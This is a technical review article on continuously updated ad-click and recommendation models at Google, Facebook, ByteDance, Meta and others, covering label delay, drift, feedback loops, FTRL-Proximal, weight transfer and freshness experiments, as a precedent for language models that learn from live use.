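# Continuously updated production systems as a precedent for AI that keeps learning

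## What continuously updated systems are and why they bear on AI that keeps learning

A continuously updated system is a deployed machine-learning model whose parameters change on a regular, largely automatic schedule, using data from its own use. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds to an input. Models that pick advertisements, rank videos and catch spam or card fraud have run this way for more than a decade, some with daily updates and a few with updates every few minutes. Developers of most large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead leave the weights unchanged after release until a new version replaces the model.

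Some researchers want AI systems to keep learning after release, and the coding-tool company Cursor already trains its model Composer on feedback from live users. If frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) go the same way, their developers will face problems that ad and recommendation engineers have worked on for years. It is unclear how much of what those engineers learned would still hold.

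### One ad, from display to updated model

When someone searches for running shoes, the search engine collects ads whose advertisers chose matching keywords, and an auction decides which ads appear, in what order and at what price per click. Advertisers pay only when somebody clicks, so a high bid on an ad that everyone ignores earns the search company nothing. The auction therefore needs both the bid and an estimate of the probability that the ad will be clicked when shown for that query. In *Ad Click Prediction*, McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013) described the model that made this estimate at Google many billions of times a day. Facebook needed the same kind of estimate for more than 750 million daily users and over a million advertisers, according to *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014). The click-through rate (CTR) of an ad or other item is the share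 of times it gets a click when shown.

Each display of an ad is called an impression. For each one, the system logs the features, which are the facts used to make the prediction, such as the words of the query and the text of the ad. It then waits and records whether the user clicks. This outcome is the label the model learns to predict, 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The features and label together make one training example.

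A simple click model has one weight for each feature. It adds up the weights of the features present and passes the sum z through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability p between 0 and 1. When the label y arrives, the system changes each of those weights by η(y − p), where η is a small step size. Suppose the model gave the shoe ad a 3% chance of a click. If the user clicks, y − p is 0.97 and the weights rise. If the user scrolls past, it is −0.03 and they fall slightly. Roughly 32 ignored impressions cancel one click, which is the right ratio for an ad that users click 3% of the time. The system then copies the new weights to the machines that serve ads, which use them for the next search for running shoes.

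Updating the model like this, as each new example or small batch arrives, is called online learning. Batch retraining means training again on stored data at intervals, either from scratch or from the last version. Google's ad model learned online from a stream and used each example once. But in an essay based on talks with about a dozen companies, the machine-learning engineer Chip Huyen reported that very few firms trained strictly one example at a time. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier when they train on new material. Another is that hardware processes examples more efficiently in batches than one at a time. Most firms that spoke of online learning trained on small batches and tested the result before deploying it widely.

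A click arrives within seconds, but nothing arrives when a user doesn't click, so somebody has to decide how long the system waits before it records a 0. Purchases are harder because a shopper may take days to buy an item after first seeing it, as Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Monolith*. The time between a prediction and the arrival of its true outcome is called the label delay, and Ktena and colleagues (2019), who studied ads on Twitter, described the dilemma it creates. If the system waits, the model becomes outdated and the company pays to store the unfinished examples. If it trains at once, it has to count every impression as a non-click until a click arrives, so the model trains on more non-clicks than really occurred. The best waiting time is not obvious.

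Models need to be updated quickly because the right answer can change. In November 2020, a Philadelphia landscaping firm called Four Seasons Total Landscaping hosted a political press conference that immediately became news. In Huyen's example, people who searched Twitter for "total landscaping" that day wanted the press conference, but a model from the day before would have sent them to gardeners. This is concept drift, a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. Drift is one cause of staleness, the loss of accuracy that comes from the age of a model's training data. Another cause is turnover. For example, an ad campaign that began this morning has an identifier that yesterday's model wasn't trained on. Ktena and colleagues tracked the share of traffic going to such new campaigns hour by hour.

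Finally, the model influences its own training data. The shoe ad could get a label only because the model rated it highly enough for it to appear on the page. Huyen's *Real-time machine learning* (2022) describes a recommender that has 10,000 items and room to show ten. Users click or ignore those ten, and the system learns nothing about the other 9,990. If it always shows the items with the best predicted odds, it keeps collecting data on popular items and never shows the rest. This is called a feedback loop, because the model's outputs shape the data it later trains on. Engineers can weaken the loop by deliberately showing some items whose appeal is uncertain, though this loses some clicks in the short term.

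### How often the weights change

At the slow end, people retrain models by hand when they have time. Huyen spoke to about 30 companies for the 2022 essay and found models that were updated once a quarter or once every six months, and some that had not been updated for a year. Firms with more mature infrastructure had automated retraining, but most of them had picked the interval by gut feeling, for example because their computers were idle at night.

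The clearest public case of roughly monthly updates is a language model. OpenAI's alias chat-latest points software developers to the model currently used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists six snapshots under that alias between May 5 and November 24, 2026, with gaps of 23 to 62 days. The entries do not mention training on users' conversations, so this case matches the timing of a continuously updated system but does not clearly meet the definition.

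Daily updates are common. *Look Before You Launch* (2026), for example, describes a model called LEAP that predicts how fast a computing job will run on different hardware and places the job accordingly. Every night, an automatic process retrains LEAP on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 job attempts, holding out the most recent day to test accuracy. It then redirects a pointer to the new model, which puts it into production without anyone editing code. The measured speed of each job LEAP places is added to the next night's data. This creates a feedback loop even without users clicking on anything, because the data show how jobs ran on the hardware LEAP chose, not how they would have run elsewhere.

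Netflix instead updates the model that assembles its homepage each day by continuing to train the previous day's version. According to *GenPage* (2026), training so large a model from scratch every day would cost too much. Each daily update uses the latest data plus a sample of older data, which is included to guard against catastrophic forgetting. At longer intervals, which its engineers can adjust, Netflix runs a much larger training pass over a broad stretch of history. Huyen reports that the food-delivery company Grubhub cut its training costs 45-fold when it switched from training from scratch every day to continuing from an existing model.

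Published examples of systems that update on a scale of hours are harder to find. *Hybrid Edge-HPC Systems for Low-Latency Data-Driven Inference* (2026) describes a research system that can produce a new model about every 135 minutes. It is related to the commercial systems but differs from them because it learns from field measurements and simulations, not from its own use. To measure staleness, the researchers compared each finished model's predictions with the next available measurements and plotted the average error against the model's age in hours. They also ran into a trade-off that any fast schedule faces, which is that training on a longer history takes longer and delays the next model.

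At the fast end, Huyen reports that the Chinese social network Weibo took ten minutes to go from learning to deployment. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built its Monolith system to send updated weights to its servers every few minutes.

A system with a daily schedule may run on data older than yesterday's, because collecting labels, training and testing all take time. *When to Retrain* (2026) cites industrial reports in which the whole process takes from hours to days. Not all companies want the fastest schedule they could build, either. Huyen notes that tastes in news and short videos can shift within the hour, while tastes in houses and cars do not. Yoo, Kang and Tong (2025), in *Continual Recommender Systems*, add that many industrial recommenders can be updated only by periodic retraining, given their scale and the resources available.

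### Language models between releases

As of late 2026, the main commercial language models are updated through separate releases instead. Anthropic ties every model name in its programming interface to one fixed set of weights. Its *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company does not update an existing model's weights and releases improved versions under new names. The purpose is to keep a model's behavior from changing overnight for businesses that have built software around it. OpenAI also issues separate releases. Its changelog lists GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November, a new flagship every seven to eleven weeks.

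That is fast by the standards of a few years ago, but frequent releases do not guarantee fresh knowledge. In mid-2026 OpenAI's *Chat Latest* promised regular updates to the model behind the alias and gave its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its knowledge of the world ends, as August 31, 2025. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* separates the last date of any training data from the date through which a model's knowledge is reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 these were July and January 2025, and its snapshot is dated September 29. Its reliable knowledge was therefore about eight months out of date on the day its weights became final. An ad-click model that far behind would have no data on most of the campaigns it had to price.

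Language models can go without continuous updates partly because language itself changes slowly. In Monolith, Liu and colleagues justify their fast updates by contrasting user interests, which can shift from one minute to the next, with patterns in language and images, which hardly change in centuries. Facts change faster, as do the tasks people bring to a chatbot, but a frozen model can often handle a new fact without any change to its weights if the fact appears in the text it is working from, such as web search results.

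Even when a model's weights are frozen, the software around them can change. Anthropic warns that its safety classifiers, its request routing and the logic that selects each word can change while the weights stay the same, sometimes causing small differences in behavior. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images and advised affected customers to run their tests again. If a developer trains its next model partly on conversations with the current one, there is also a feedback loop, even without continuous updating. That loop runs once per release, and staff have weeks to inspect the new model before anyone uses it. If a model updated daily from use, they would have only hours, and most of the inspection would have to be automatic.

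### The question, and the evidence for an answer

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error toward a score), founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations of it need constant updating. Ad engineers reached a similar conclusion about their own, much narrower domain for commercial reasons.

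If frontier models began to learn from use, they would have the same feedback loop as these systems, in which people react to outputs, the reactions become training data, and the changed model goes back to the same people. Some lessons may not carry over, though, because the outputs and the feedback differ a good deal. A click model produces one number about one narrow event, and the user supplies the label just by clicking or not clicking. Language models produce advice, software and argument, and no single act by the user reliably marks a good answer.

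The evidence comes from several kinds of sources, all with known faults. Engineers' accounts give the most detail on how the systems work, but companies mostly publish successes, though McMahan and colleagues also list ideas that failed at Google. Huyen left out some details because companies regarded them as a competitive advantage, and has since founded a firm in the field. Experiments on stored data can compare fresh models with old ones precisely, but they can't show how users would have reacted to outputs they never saw. Theory and simulation can follow a feedback loop for thousands of rounds, but the simulated users behave as the researcher assumed they would. Field experiments and audits on live platforms involve real people, but they are usually too short to catch slow changes, and outside auditors see only what the platform exposes.

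In laboratory attacks on spam filters, researchers can measure the damage exactly, but they often give the attacker knowledge that a real spammer would lack. Operators of spam and fraud filters face real attacks, but they can count only the ones they notice, and they have good reason to keep their defenses vague. Outage records and engineers' recollections cover only the failures that somebody traced and chose to write down. Case reports, such as those on Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day of its release in 2016, are well known because the events were dramatic, and they are little help in estimating how often such incidents happen. The most direct evidence comes from language models that already train on live feedback, but it is also the newest and scarcest, and much of it comes from companies with a product to sell.

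## Engineers' accounts of how ad-click and recommendation models train continuously

Engineers at Google, Facebook, ByteDance and other companies have described their training pipelines in papers for more than a decade, and the order of the steps has barely changed. The system logs each impression, joins it to its outcome, trains on the result, checks the model's accuracy and publishes new weights to the machines that serve users. Some companies now complete all these steps in under an hour. Over the same period, the models have grown from a single layer of weights to neural networks that can fill several terabytes.

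### Logging impressions and joining them to outcomes

A training example has to record the features as they were when the model made its prediction. Suppose a music service builds the example an hour later from the listener's current history. That history includes the song the model was supposed to predict, so the model learns to copy an answer it won't have in live use.

Yandex Music, a streaming service, avoids this by logging every request, according to *Sona Technical Report* (2026). When its recommender SONA answers a request, the system records the request's identifier and when the listener's history ended. After the listening session closes, the system rebuilds the history up to that moment, using the same code that prepares data for live requests. It rebuilds histories because each can run to 8,192 events, and attaching a copy to every event would multiply network traffic by orders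 of magnitude. Filters then remove suspected bots, and a blacklist drops sessions served by experimental models so that those models' choices don't feed back into the training data.

Facebook's 2014 paper on ad clicks describes the next step, joining, in which a program called the online joiner matches clicks to impressions as both stream in. The system gives each request for ads an identifier and attaches it to the ads it shows and to any clicks on them. The joiner puts every impression, with its features, into a first-in, first-out queue. When a click arrives, the joiner uses the identifier to find the matching impression and marks it as clicked. When its waiting window ends, each impression leaves the queue and enters the training data, labeled 1 if a click arrived in time and 0 if none did.

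Ktena and colleagues described a tradeoff at Twitter in which a longer window for matching clicks to ads makes the training data older, while a shorter one misses more clicks. If an ad's true click-through rate is 3% and the joiner catches 95% of its clicks, the training data will show 2.85%, and the model will learn to underestimate the rate. Facebook's engineers reported that a window small enough to fit in memory could reduce this bias to a fraction of a percent, and that they could measure and correct the rest.

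For slower outcomes such as purchases, ByteDance's Monolith keeps recent features in memory and moves those that have waited longer to disk, where it can still match them to a late purchase. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's method, a controller that assigns work to its ad models and can resend earlier events to them with new labels. A record may change because a click arrives late or because spam detection runs after the event has arrived and alters the data.

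More recent systems still wait. *CS3* (2026) describes a recommender in which every displayed item goes through a waiting period before its log becomes training data. SONA keeps a session open for at least 15 minutes, partly so the request log can catch up with the listener's actions.

### The training step in Google's 2013 ad model

McMahan and colleagues described a logistic regression, the kind of simple click model that priced the shoe ad, but with billions of weights. Ordinary online learning gives such a model accurate predictions, but it almost never sets a weight to exactly zero. Google copied the model to many data centers, and each nonzero weight took up memory in all of them. Its engineers therefore used an algorithm called FTRL-Proximal ("Follow The (Proximally) Regularized Leader"), which uses penalties to set many weights to exactly zero. Without those penalties, it produces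 the same weights as ordinary gradient descent.

For each feature, the trainer stores two running totals, z and n. (This z is a different quantity from the sum of weights that goes into the logistic function.) When an example arrives, the trainer first works out the weight w of every feature present:

w = 0 if |z| ≤ λ1

w = −(z − sgn(z)·λ1) / ((β + √n)/α + λ2) otherwise

Here sgn(z) is 1 if z is positive and −1 if it is negative. Engineers choose the four constants. α and β control the step size, λ1 is the threshold that z must pass before the weight leaves zero, and λ2 holds down large weights. The model then predicts a probability p in the usual way. Once the label y arrives, the trainer computes the error g = p − y and updates both totals:

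z ← z + g − σw, where σ = (√(n + g²) − √n)/α

n ← n + g²

z accumulates the feature's errors and n accumulates their squares. The σw term adjusts z for the step size shrinking as n grows.

For example, suppose α = 0.1 and β = 1, there are no penalties, every total starts at zero, and an impression has only one feature. All the weights are zero, so the model predicts p = 0.5. The user clicks, so g = −0.5. The totals become z = −0.5 and n = 0.25, and the new weight is 0.5 / ((1 + 0.5)/0.1), or about 0.033. The next time this feature appears, the model will predict a slightly higher chance of a click.

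If λ1 is 1 instead, the same step gives the same totals, but the weight stays at zero until the magnitude of z exceeds 1. The first click brings z to −0.5 and the second to −1, so the weight doesn't change. The third brings z to −1.5, and the weight moves to about 0.027. Since g always lies between −1 and 1, a feature that occurs only once can never pass this threshold, whatever the model predicted. This excludes many features. In some of Google's models, half of all unique features occurred just once in a training set of billions of examples.

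A simpler rule is to ignore each feature until it has occurred a set number of times. McMahan and colleagues tried this and found that, for equal accuracy, it left 216% more nonzero weights than FTRL-Proximal did. They also found that the trainer should keep its totals for a feature even while the weight is zero, because methods that discarded these totals during training lost too much accuracy. Zero weights therefore save memory mainly on the serving machines. To save memory during training as well, they used a compact counter to add features to the model only after their first few appearances. In the best test, this cut memory use by 66% and worsened the main error measure by only 0.008%.

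The algorithm also gives each feature its own learning rate, α/(β + √n). McMahan and colleagues illustrate why with a model that estimates the odds of heads for ten coins. After thousands of flips of the first coin and only two of the second, a new flip should change the model's estimate for the first very little and its estimate for the second a lot. A single rate that declines with the total number of flips would treat both coins alike. In an ad system, the word "shoes" is like the first coin and this morning's new campaign like the second. With the constants above, the rate falls from 0.067 after the first click to about 0.009 once n reaches 100.

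Google tested two models that were identical except that one used a single learning rate and the other used a separate rate for each feature, tuning α separately for both. The model with per-feature rates had 11.2% lower AucLoss, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked impression below a randomly chosen unclicked one. Google's engineers considered a 1% reduction large. A drawback of the method is that n only grows, so a feature with years of data will adjust slowly if tastes drift and its meaning changes.

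Training on every ignored ad would waste computing power, since clicks are rare and carry more information. Google kept all queries with at least one click and only a fraction r of the rest, then multiplied the weight of each example from the unclicked queries by 1/r. If it kept one in ten, each of those examples counted ten times, so the predicted probabilities stayed correct on average. Anil, Gadanho and colleagues (2022), in *On the Factory Floor*, report that Google later also kept only a sample of the ads that were so far down the page that the user probably never saw them. They warn against very small sampling rates, because the large weights needed to compensate can make training unstable. Liu and colleagues' Monolith system instead trains on the skewed sample and corrects its predictions when it serves users.

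### Testing on each example before learning from it

Machine-learning researchers usually set aside some data for testing and never train on it. When a model learns from a stream, this test data soon becomes old, and the model loses the benefit of training on it. Google uses progressive validation instead. The model has to make a prediction before it can learn from an example anyway, so the system saves that prediction and scores it against the label before the model trains on the example. Every example is therefore used for both testing and training, and the score always reflects the newest data, as in live use.

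McMahan and colleagues collected these scores hourly and broke them down by country, query topic and page layout, because a small overall gain can hide a loss in one country. The raw scores are hard to interpret alone because the lowest possible score depends on the click rate. Even if a model predicts the true rate exactly, its average logarithmic loss, a standard measure of error for probabilities, can't fall below 0.69 for ads that half of users click, or about 0.10 for ads that 2% click. Click rates vary by country and time of day, so the score changes even when the model's quality does not. Google's engineers therefore looked at the percentage difference in score between a new model and a baseline on the same examples.

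By 2022 Google's search-ads model was a neural network with billions of weights, and it still trained continuously. Anil and colleagues report that it trained on more than 100 billion examples in a single pass, in chronological order, and kept learning as new ones arrived. Each update used a batch that could contain millions of examples. Dozens of engineers may be trying to improve one such model at once. Progressive validation lets them compare their versions on logged data, which takes fewer resources than testing on live traffic, but the logs cover only ads that an earlier model had selected.

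Kurian and colleagues describe two phases of training. In the first, which they call initial training, a new model works through months or years of past events in a couple of days, using 64 to 256 of Google's specialized chips. Once it has caught up, it can only learn as fast as new events arrive, so one to four chips are usually enough. Keeping a model current therefore takes far less computing power than building a new one. *Rec-Distill* (2026) describes the same two phases, batch training followed by streaming, as general practice in industrial recommendation and advertising.

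After catching up, Google's models train in cycles of, for example, one hour. At the end of each cycle, the controller makes every part of the pipeline finish its outstanding work and then saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the model's state. If any part fails, the controller saves nothing, and the next cycle starts from the last good checkpoint and trains on the missed data. This prevents a crash from making the model skip events or learn from them twice. The system also halts a model when an error occurs, such as a number too large for the computer to represent, and an engineer has to step in before training resumes. These safeguards detect failures in the training process, so they would not catch a model that trained smoothly on misleading data.

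### Moving new weights to the serving machines

Training and serving usually run on separate machines, so new weights have to be copied from one to the other. McMahan and colleagues shrank Google's model partly by storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 64, which cut the memory for weights by 75% with no measurable loss of accuracy. Later recommenders were too large for such savings to suffice. Most of their parameters are in embedding tables, which hold a learned vector of numbers for each user, video or other identifier. The rest, called dense weights, form the neural network that combines these vectors.

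Liu and colleagues report that ByteDance's models usually take up several terabytes. Replacing a whole model at once would strain the network and require twice the memory while the new copy arrived, and the service can't stop during the transfer. Monolith therefore trains on one set of machines, serves from another, and sends only what has changed between them. During training, it lists the identifiers whose vectors have changed since the last transfer. Every minute or so, it sends those vectors to the serving machines and starts a new list.

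In Liu and colleagues' example, 100,000 identifiers change in a minute, and each has a vector of 1,024 numbers. At four bytes per number, the changed vectors total about 400 megabytes, less than a thousandth of a multi-terabyte model. Sending only what has changed doesn't help with dense weights, because they change with every batch. But they change slowly, so ByteDance sends them only once a day, when traffic is lowest. Users therefore get a model that is partly minutes old and partly up to a day old. Liu and colleagues saw no obvious loss of quality from the mismatch.

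ByteDance's engineers were surprised by how rarely they needed to back up Monolith, their recommendation system. Suppose the copy of the model being trained is spread over 1,000 machines, and each has a 0.01% chance of failing on any day. About one machine will then fail every ten days. With daily backups and 15 million daily users spread evenly over the machines, each failure erases one day of learning about 15,000 users. ByteDance judged this acceptable and stopped making backups more often than that. Monolith loses little mainly because each user's vector is stored on one machine, so the same reasoning might not apply to a model whose knowledge is less neatly divided.

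Other companies divide their models in a similar way. Facebook's 2014 paper had already suggested retraining its feature-processing decision trees every day or so and updating the linear model on top of them almost in real time. *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025) describes a system that trains the full model daily and makes smaller updates during the day. The smaller updates freeze one component's dense weights and change only the embedding tables, to keep what the component has learned stable. According to *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025), a full transfer can take minutes, and production systems commonly group updates and send only the differences.

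Fast updates can go wrong if the same information reaches the serving machines by more than one route. Na, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe such a problem at Instagram Reels, Meta's short-video feed, in *Memory Layer*. An early ranking stage has to score about a thousand videos per request within milliseconds, so it looks up a stored vector for each video instead of computing one on the spot. New vectors arrived in about five minutes, but every hour a full copy of the model overwrote them with older vectors built from a delayed data source, and the recommended videos became noticeably less recent. The model always used fresh vectors in training, and its prediction error was 5 to 12% higher in live use, depending on the task.

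To address this, Meta had the trainer write its vectors into the same table that the serving machines read. The system now sends changes every 15 seconds, and 99% reach the serving machines within about 21 seconds. On one task, predicting which videos later ranking stages would pick, the gap between live and training error fell from 12.11% to 1.64%. The remaining gap comes partly from rounding the vectors to save space and partly from outdated vectors, since each video's vector reflects the weights at the time the trainer last processed that video.

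SONA's serving machines receive new weights every ten minutes, but a listener's action takes a median of 45 minutes to affect the live model, and 60 minutes at the 99th percentile. The 15-minute session window and the ten-minute release cycle account for most of the delay, and queues, training and uploading for the rest. *Gryphon-v2* (2026), which describes a recommender of similar design, reports the same ten-minute cycle and a live model that has typically trained on events less than an hour old. In both systems, part of the model learns to copy the scores of a larger "teacher" model. The engineers refresh the teacher only once a day, so some of what the live model learns comes from a teacher that may be a day behind.

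### Kuaishou's generative recommender

SONA and Gryphon-v2 are generative recommenders, a newer class of model. Each item has a short code of several tokens, and the model recommends an item by generating its code one token at a time, much as a language model generates text. A generative recommender trained on a live stream is more like a chatbot that learns from its users than Google's click model is.

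*TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that picks live-stream advertisements at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform whose ad system serves more than 400 million people a day. In these ads a presenter sells products on camera. The products, prices and stock can change within minutes while the stream keeps the same identifier, so a fixed code for the ad would soon be out of date. TAGR recomputes each active ad's code, a sequence of tokens, every minute from the current scene and products. The set of possible tokens stays fixed, so the model can keep using what it has learned about them. About 90% of ads keep the same first token for the whole stream, while the later, more detailed tokens are freer to change.

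The model trains in two ways on the same stream of user activity. Most of the time, it learns to predict the code of the next ad a user responded to. An example gets more weight if the user went on to click the shopping cart or place an order, or if the user or the ad is worth more to the business.

Every 200 training steps, the system runs a short round of reinforcement learning. The current model produces 20 candidate ads for each request, and the system scores each one. It then makes the model more likely to produce the candidates that scored above the group's average and less likely to produce the others. The method is a variant of GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced for training language models to solve mathematical problems. The candidates are on-policy data because they come from the model being trained.

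Users don't see these candidates, so their scores can't come directly from clicks. One score measures how close the candidate's code is to that of the ad the user responded to next. The other comes from a reward model, which predicts whether the user would enter the live stream and how much revenue the ad would bring. The reward model is trained on real users' entries, but its revenue data are estimates from a third model, which makes the final ranking. An error in that ranking model could therefore pass into TAGR's training without any user having reacted to it.

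Ye and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning should run continuously instead of in bursts. When they applied it at every step, the loss on predicting real user behavior swung widely and settled at about 1.68. With a burst every 200 steps, the loss settled at 1.53, the average reward was higher (0.913 against 0.864), and training used a third of the resources. A version that learned from the candidates of an older, fixed model did worst, with a loss of 1.79 and a reward of 0.675. In this system, the model's reward was higher when it spent most of its training imitating real user behavior. This is a single comparison by the system's designers, but it bears directly on how often a model should learn from a score rather than from examples.

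In a several-week live test on over 40 million users, TAGR brought in 16.1% more revenue than the older system. Ye and colleagues credit 2.6 percentage points of this to the reinforcement-learning stage. The test compared whole designs, including the new codes and way of representing users, so it doesn't show how much Kuaishou gained from training continuously.

### What the companies leave out

These accounts are probably reliable on how data moves through a pipeline, since other engineers would notice if the design made no sense. The results they report are harder to check. Na and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside Meta can reproduce their results exactly, because the data are internal. Liu and colleagues report the improvement in a live ads model only as a percentage, without the starting accuracy.

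The accounts omit some details of the schedule. Ye and colleagues say that new parameters reach Kuaishou's serving machines "periodically" but give no interval. Liu and colleagues explain where Monolith stores features in case a purchase comes late, but not how long it keeps them before recording that there was no purchase, though this choice affects every probability the model learns.

The accounts also include surprisingly little about how a new version is checked between training and release. The description of SONA's loop lists several filters on the training data, but no test that a new version must pass before it replaces the old one ten minutes later. Monolith's description includes no such test either. The companies may well have one and consider it too routine or too sensitive to publish. Details of such a test would be among the most useful things to learn for anyone who wants to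 know how to update a language model safely from live use.

The papers contain even less about failures. McMahan and colleagues list four unsuccessful ideas, all modeling techniques that failed to improve accuracy, such as randomly dropping features during training. None of the four is a case of live training going wrong. Kurian and colleagues come closer, reporting that over one week, the models Google's system had put on hold would have needed about two and a half times as many chips as all the models then in training. But that figure combines serious errors with routine waits for data, and they do not report how many faulty models were used to price real ads.

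## Experiments on what fresher training data gains

Engineers can measure the value of faster updates in two ways. In a replay, they train a model on the earlier part of a stored log, test it on the later part, and vary how often it updates along the way. In a live test, they randomly assign users to models with fresher or older training data. Most published measurements are replays, which are cheaper and don't give any user the worse model. Replays usually measure prediction accuracy, but companies care more about clicks and sales, and engineers often have to guess how much better accuracy will improve those.

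### Ad clicks replayed from logs

For a 2014 paper on predicting ad clicks, Facebook engineers trained a model on one day of data and tested it on each of the next six days. They measured its error by normalized entropy, which is the model's average logarithmic loss divided by the loss from predicting the overall click rate for every ad, so lower is better. If users click 2% of ads, predicting that rate every time gives a loss of about 0.098, so a model with a loss of 0.088 has a normalized entropy of 0.90. The model became less accurate as it aged, and the engineers estimated that training daily instead of weekly would reduce normalized entropy by about 1%.

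This was a good gain by the standards of the field. A typical attempt to improve the model's features gained a few tenths of a percent, so daily training gained as much as several such attempts. It also gained nearly a third as much as the paper's main innovation, which used decision trees to transform the features before they reached the linear model and gained about 3.4%.

Liu and colleagues at ByteDance tested much shorter intervals, using seven days of public ad logs from the advertising company Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days, then split the last two into 10, 50 or 100 consecutive pieces, equivalent to updating about every five hours, every hour or every half hour. An online model made predictions for each piece before training on it, while a batch model stopped training after day five. They measured AUC, the share of pairs of one clicked and one unclicked ad that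 a model ranks correctly (100% minus Google's AucLoss).

| Update interval | Online AUC | Batch AUC | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 | 0.37 |

The first ten updates gained 0.24 points, the next forty added 0.10, and another fifty added only 0.03. Part of that last gain is noise, since the online score rose by just 0.02. Liu and colleagues concluded that the interval should be as short as possible, but the shortest they replayed was 30 minutes, and the gains had nearly levelled off by then. The total gain still removes about 1.8% of the model's ranking errors, and Google's engineers considered 1% large.

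Meta found that a much larger ads model got worse faster without updates. In *QuickUpdate*, Matam, Ramezani and colleagues (2024) replayed a recorded stream of real data and compared models of different ages with one that was fully up to date. After seven hours without an update, normalized entropy was more than 0.6% worse. In 2014, Facebook had gained only about 1% by going from weekly to daily training. The two models are too different for a strict comparison, but newer recommenders store far more information about individual users and ads, which probably goes out of date sooner. Meta tolerates a loss of 0.01% when it designs ways to compress its models, so the loss after seven hours was more than 60 times that limit.

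Meta could not send the whole model more often. In ten minutes of training, 58% of the model changed, so sending even just the changes every ten minutes would use more bandwidth than sending a full copy every hour. QuickUpdate instead ranks the rows of the embedding tables by how much their training statistics have changed since the last update. It sends the top 5% every ten minutes and a full copy every six hours. In the replay, this kept the loss below 0.01% for more than six hours and used less than a thirteenth of the bandwidth of sending full copies every ten minutes. Sending 1% was not enough. Most of the benefit of freshness therefore came from updating a small part of the model, provided that the engineers picked the right part. When they ranked rows by accumulated statistics, a 10% update recovered only 70% of the available gain, compared with 100% when they ranked rows by recent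 change.

*Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* describes LiveUpdate, a system that researchers at Hong Kong Baptist University and ByteDance designed to avoid sending updated parameters to the serving machines. LiveUpdate uses the last ten minutes of logged requests to train a small correction to the embedding tables on the serving machines, whose processors were never more than about 20% busy. Over one hour, its average AUC was 0.09 to 0.20% higher than that of a conventional system that sent all changed parameters every ten minutes. A model with no updates during the hour had a lower AUC than the conventional system, by 0.19% on the public Avazu ad data, 1.29% on ByteDance's own data and 2.24% on Criteo.

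LiveUpdate's Criteo result is hard to reconcile with Monolith's. Monolith let a model go without updates for up to two days on Criteo data and reported a loss of only 0.37 points, but in LiveUpdate's tests a single hour without updates led to a loss several times as large. The starting point may explain some of the difference, because LiveUpdate began from a model saved on the first day, while Monolith's model had already trained for five days. A model with little training can learn a lot from any additional data, fresh or not. Replays often mix the effect of more data with the effect of newer data, because the updated model has seen more examples as well as newer ones. To separate the two, researchers would have to train the stale model on an equal amount of extra old data, and none of these replays did so.

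LiveUpdate also estimates that its gains would raise revenue by 1.6 to 4.1%. The estimate is based on ratios of revenue to AUC from earlier studies at ByteDance and Tencent, not on a live test.

### Years of listening and days of delay

Some recommenders can go much longer without updates. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) describes a Spotify experiment with HSTU, a generative recommender design from Meta. The researchers trained the model on the music and podcast histories of about 10,000 users up to January 2022 and tested it on later listening. The metric, NDCG@50, is higher when the item a listener played next is nearer the top of the model's 50 best guesses. The score was 3% below its initial level on the one-week test set, 8% below at one month, 12% at one year and 31% at three years, so most of the first year's decline came in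 the first month.

The researchers then updated the model every six months, using all or part of the new data. They measured how much of the gap between never retraining and retraining on all the new data each partial update closed. A random fifth of the data closed 38% of the gap after one year and 42% after three, while a carefully chosen fifth closed 72% and 78%. To choose this fifth, they looked for listening histories that would change the model's weights in similar directions to 100 histories from the latest month, while avoiding near-duplicates. This selection takes extra computation because the model has to process every candidate history first. But the results suggest that a company can get most of the benefit of retraining without training on everything its users do.

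Recommendations can also be stale when the model is current, because many services compute them in advance and store them, so a user may get a list made yesterday. Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, measured this effect at Netflix, their employer, by replaying evaluations with increasing delays. They used the mean reciprocal rank, which scores 1 if the right title comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. For predictions of long-term taste, the score never changed by more than 4%. For short-term engagement, which depends on what the viewer has just been doing, it fell by 31% after 24 hours and 41% after 48. For a third group of tasks, driven by timing and new releases, it fell by 18% after 48 hours.

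Updating the weights more often would not fix this, because the stored list still wouldn't reflect what the viewer had watched since. Netflix partly compensated by changing what the model learns to predict. If a viewer is likely to watch title A and then title B, a list used two days later should probably recommend B. Netflix therefore trained the model to predict several future titles, with the sooner ones counting more. With a 48-hour delay, this raised scores by 22 to 28%. When the system responded immediately, it raised scores for long-term taste but lowered them for the other two groups, for which the next title was still the best target.

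### When daily refreshing made a model worse

In *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that fresh data could make a search ranker at the shopping company Shopee less accurate. The ranker learns in two stages, somewhat like a language model. Pretraining teaches it to predict which items a user will interact with later, and task training then teaches it to predict clicks and orders. In a 28-day replay, every version of the ranker predicted each day's outcomes before continuing its task training on them.

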